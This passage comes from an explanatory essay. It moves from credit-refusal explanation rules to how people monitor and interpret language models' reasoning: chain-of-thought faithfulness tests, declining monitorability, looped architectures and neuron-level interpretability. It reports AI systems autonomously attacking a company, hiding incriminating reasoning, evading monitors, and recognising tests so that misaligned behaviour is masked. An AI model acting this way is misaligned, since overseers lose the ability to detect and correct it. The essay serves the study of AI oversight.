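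Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether people can effectively use the new right before 2 December 2027. In a July 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but not Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. For the systems covered by Article 86, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the uses affected include creditworthiness assessment.

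### Informative reasons or standard phrases

Some rules on credit notices forbid specific evasions. A lender may not give "incomplete application" as its reason if it had enough information to decide, and it may not say only that it used a credit report. If it refused someone because of overdue debts, it must say so in the notice. Together with the CFPB's concern about checklists, these rules suggest that officials expected lenders to give stock reasons that explained little, but they don't show how often lenders did. CK's case is more direct evidence that a company with a legal duty to explain can still give a misleading explanation, though a dispute that reaches the EU's highest court is unlikely to be typical.

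These duties are also likely to have some benefit. Regulation B makes lenders identify reasons for individual refusals, which they might otherwise have no commercial reason to do. An applicant who learns that a payment record caused the refusal can check that record for mistakes. Haag's review does not measure this benefit, because it covers people using a prediction to make a decision, not people trying to correct or contest a decision about themselves.

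The American credit rules protect applicants better against false reasons than against uninformative ones. "Length of residence" may be accurate and still leave an applicant with little idea of what to do. A regulator could investigate both problems by recalculating the reasons for a sample of refusals, then asking the applicants what they thought they needed to change. Checking the reasons has become harder for small-business loans. Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that a 2026 rule removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must submit.

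## Language models: written reasoning and internal inspection

A lender that used a language model to assess loan applications could get a fluent explanation with every refusal. The explanation might read better than a scorecard notice but be unrelated to why the model refused the loan.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and do a limited amount of calculation for each. The leading models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can write down a partial result and use it later, as people do with long division on paper. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that on sufficiently difficult tasks this writing is a necessary part of the calculation. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can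 help produce it, so it is more likely to be faithful than REX's accounts, which REX composed after the expert system had finished.

In the other main approach, interpretability, researchers try to find out what the numbers inside the network stand for, instead of relying on what the model writes.

### What people learn from the chain of thought

In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, as saying that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. OpenAI had a monitoring system that checked chains of thought for misbehaviour, but it was not running at the time. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that the company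 believes the system would probably have caught the attack.

In trials of expert systems, people opened few explanations when they already agreed with the advice. Automated monitoring avoids this problem because a program can check every chain of thought, whether or not anyone is suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

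### Planting a hint

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to the question. Suppose they ask a model a multiple-choice question about a silent garden pump, and it chooses "blown fuse". They ask again, adding that an experienced repairer suspects the motor, and this time it chooses "dead motor". The repairer's remark evidently changed the answer. If the chain of thought mentions only the lack of humming, it is unfaithful because it omits the remark.

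The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint. If a hint changes 50 answers out of 200, and the chain of thought mentions it in 37 of those 50, the rate is 74%.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 39% of the time. A replication in *Lie to Me* (2026) found a rate of 74.8%, but it used more explicit hints and counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in between. These rates depend heavily on the test setup, so neither is a fixed property of the model. Even at the higher rate, the model failed to mention the influence in about one in four influenced answers.

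*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models. Its explanation, that rewarding models by fixed rules encourages faithful reasoning, is only a hypothesis.

A hint test, like changing the asthma entry in a pneumonia patient's record, can reveal only an influence that somebody thought to plant. It also catches only one type of unfaithfulness, in which the model reaches an answer and then writes a plausible case for it. Davies and Bearman describe two others. The model may depend on the extra calculation that writing allows, even though the words don't reflect what it is calculating, or its choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers test for these by altering parts of the reasoning, or rewording it without changing its apparent meaning,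 and checking whether the answers get worse. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

### A fragile opportunity

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which called reading models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Readable reasoning could disappear if developers changed how they train models or adopted designs that do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

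By late 2026, all three leading American developers had reported signs of this. Their reports concern monitorability (how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading what a model writes) and control (how well a model can alter its written reasoning when told to).

| Model | What its developer reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially less monitorable than earlier models, with substantially more control than GPT-5.6 Sol |
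| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Slightly more control than Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Harder to monitor than past models, but still legible, with no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro for reasoning of the same length |

The Mythos 5.2 result comes from Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), and the others come from Davies and Bearman's audit. The developers use different tests, most of them private, so the table cannot show which company's model is easiest to monitor. The comparisons between each model and its company's earlier models are more informative.

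More control does not mean that a model is hiding anything. OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade its monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so (*Safety overview*, 2026). However, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

The change was quick. In an earlier study, OpenAI had found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and worse at it after more post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). The company took this as good news. But in November it reported that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase this control, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will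 become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. It bases this forecast on models' control over their chains of thought and on how well they reason without writing, and calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

### When the design changes

An ordinary language model sends each token through a fixed series of layers once. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, sends it through some of the layers several times. Looping lets the model do more computation before it writes anything, and can make it cheaper to run. In September 2026 Kahn reported that OpenAI had used looping for part of Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible, though Davies and Bearman note that the company has not categorically confirmed the design.

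Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that did not depend on the architecture. The November study, which he helped supervise, partly supports both sides, because some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps, but so did making a model better at predicting text before any further training. Banning loops would therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it. Raschka (2026) also treats any link between looping and hidden reasoning as an open question in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped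 Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

This is the conflict between explanation and choice of method that Davis described in 1980. MYCIN's builders could accept limits on their program because rules already suited their problem, but a company that gives up looping may also give up a cheaper or more capable model.

### Looking inside the network

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, that depends on the text so far. The model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to its running state, which later layers use. To understand a neuron, researchers look at the passages that activate it strongly and the words it makes more or less likely.

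For several years, most interpretability researchers thought it was hopeless to try to understand single neurons. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for humans to interpret, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

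Researchers responded by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hoped each feature would stand for one concept. This method shares a weakness with rule extraction in the 1990s, because people study a substitute for the network. A sparse autoencoder is usually a closer substitute than one of TREPAN's trees, because it has to reproduce the network's internal activations, not just its answers. But it never reproduces them perfectly, and what it misses could matter.

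#### The argument of 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that recent advances had opened the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers might understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing the most ambitious version of this goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nearly complete reverse-engineering of a network still feels far out of reach. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how closely the features reproduced the activations. In hindsight, they could not tell from the size of the error how well they understood a model. They learned more from practical tasks, where many of the results were disappointing. For example,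 they had predicted that a detector built on readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

Instead the team proposed working on specific safety problems and checking progress with measurable tasks. Their main example was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Interpretability researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%, so they could tell that the perfect score was misleading without a general theory of the model.

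Readers disagreed about the new direction. One commenter objected that major scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who choose projects for their near-term effect may give up on understanding intelligence before they know what they have lost. Another replied that most progress comes from partial improvements. The first commenter also suggested that the rise of deep learning was an example of the field putting the study of cognition on hold to improve scores. This resembles the claim about expert systems, but it concerns scientific understanding rather than harm, and the commenter admitted to not having checked the history.

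Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Wiblin's summary of Nanda's view is that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

#### Neurons again

Less than a year later, other researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's workings as the features of sparse autoencoders did. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to find one of the original examples of superposition, made the broadest case in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread that example.

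Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the language model Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The 90% and 1.7% figures are not directly comparable because both the models and the tools have changed. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

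Two studies from November support much of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that people could describe neurons concisely and predict when they would activate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to a model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The texts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its contribution is the same each time. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

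Shone and Dunlap then tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it.

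These results make the parts of a network look much more readable than people thought in 2023, but the whole network is not yet readable. XCON's rules were readable too, yet they combined in unpredictable ways, and a language model has far more neurons than XCON had rules. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Encouragingly, these neurons generally represented related concepts, but researchers still have to work out how they combine.

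#### Having a model describe the numbers

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that turns activations directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both receive a greater reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

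This partly solves the problem with REX, whose explanations nobody had to check against the expert system's reasoning. Here, a description that left out too much would make the activation hard to rebuild. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and a description could include a false remark that barely affected how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested without writing so, which a reader of the chain of thought would have missed.

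### Old and new explanations compared

| Method | What it records | Who can read it | Faithful? | If the underlying method changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's rule trace | Rules tried and facts used | Doctors, with some effort | Yes, for the steps that used rules | Works only for rules of the same form |
| XPLAIN's justifications | The reason for each step in the program | Doctors | Yes, about why the step is there | Needs a program derived from stated principles |
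| REX's accounts | A few clues, joined by separate knowledge | Most users | Partly, depending on the filter | Can work with many methods |
| TREPAN's trees | A network's answers to many cases | Anyone who can follow 15 questions | Only in matching most answers | Works with any model people can query |
| Chain of thought | Text written before the answer | Most people, for now | Often, but not reliably | Weakens as models do more without writing |
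| Neuron inspection | Activity inside the network | Specialists with software | The activity is real, but descriptions of it can be wrong | Worked on several recent designs |

A chain of thought can justify advice, as XPLAIN did when it explained why high calcium matters. But XPLAIN had demonstrably used the reason it gave, while a language model can write the same reason without having relied on it.

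MYCIN's trace and the chain of thought also have similar origins. The trace grew out of a debugging command, and models write out their reasoning because it helps them solve problems. Both gave people explanations with little extra work. But such by-products last only while they serve another purpose, and models are getting better at solving problems without written steps. XPLAIN's reasons took a lot of work because Swartout had to design for them, but they did not depend on serving another purpose.

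Interpretability depends on architecture too, and changing the architecture can help or hurt. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, an older image model, he found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After design changes that other researchers had introduced to help networks learn, not to make them readable, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The training data and model size were the same. He found roughly similar results for two common designs of language model, but his essay doesn't establish how well the approach would work on a heavily looped one.

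### Has the concern been dropped?

The laboratories' public statements and research suggest that the worry did not fade during 2025 and 2026, as it should have if people stop worrying once AI works. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of its monitorability tests for others to use, in Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed Astra's lower monitorability at launch, as the 2025 joint paper had recommended. Pachocki co-wrote that paper, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Three days after the launch, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

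Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards near-term safety work, as DeepMind's did. Lindsey says one reason is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. In this case, a gain in capability made people want more explanation research.

A company's decisions about products are better evidence than its words or research, because a delay costs it more. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Neither decision was specifically about explanation, but in both cases a safety concern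 changed what a company did with a more capable system.

Critics can point out that OpenAI released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI defends the release by saying that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The company also added monitoring to all external uses in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power.

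That defence is weaker than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score had come from recognising the tests, and OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty with its own model. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the results alongside Astra's awareness of being evaluated. Written reasoning is one place where people might notice that a model has recognised a test. OpenAI was therefore relying more heavily on good behaviour while this means of checking it was getting worse.

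The delays may also be too short to matter much. In December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands that sometimes hurt the company, but still considers its safety culture inadequate.

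A better measure would be the share of a laboratory's staff and computing power that goes to safety, tracked over several years. Published figures are scarce. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. That is small for an industry of this size, but one year's estimate for one type of research can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.
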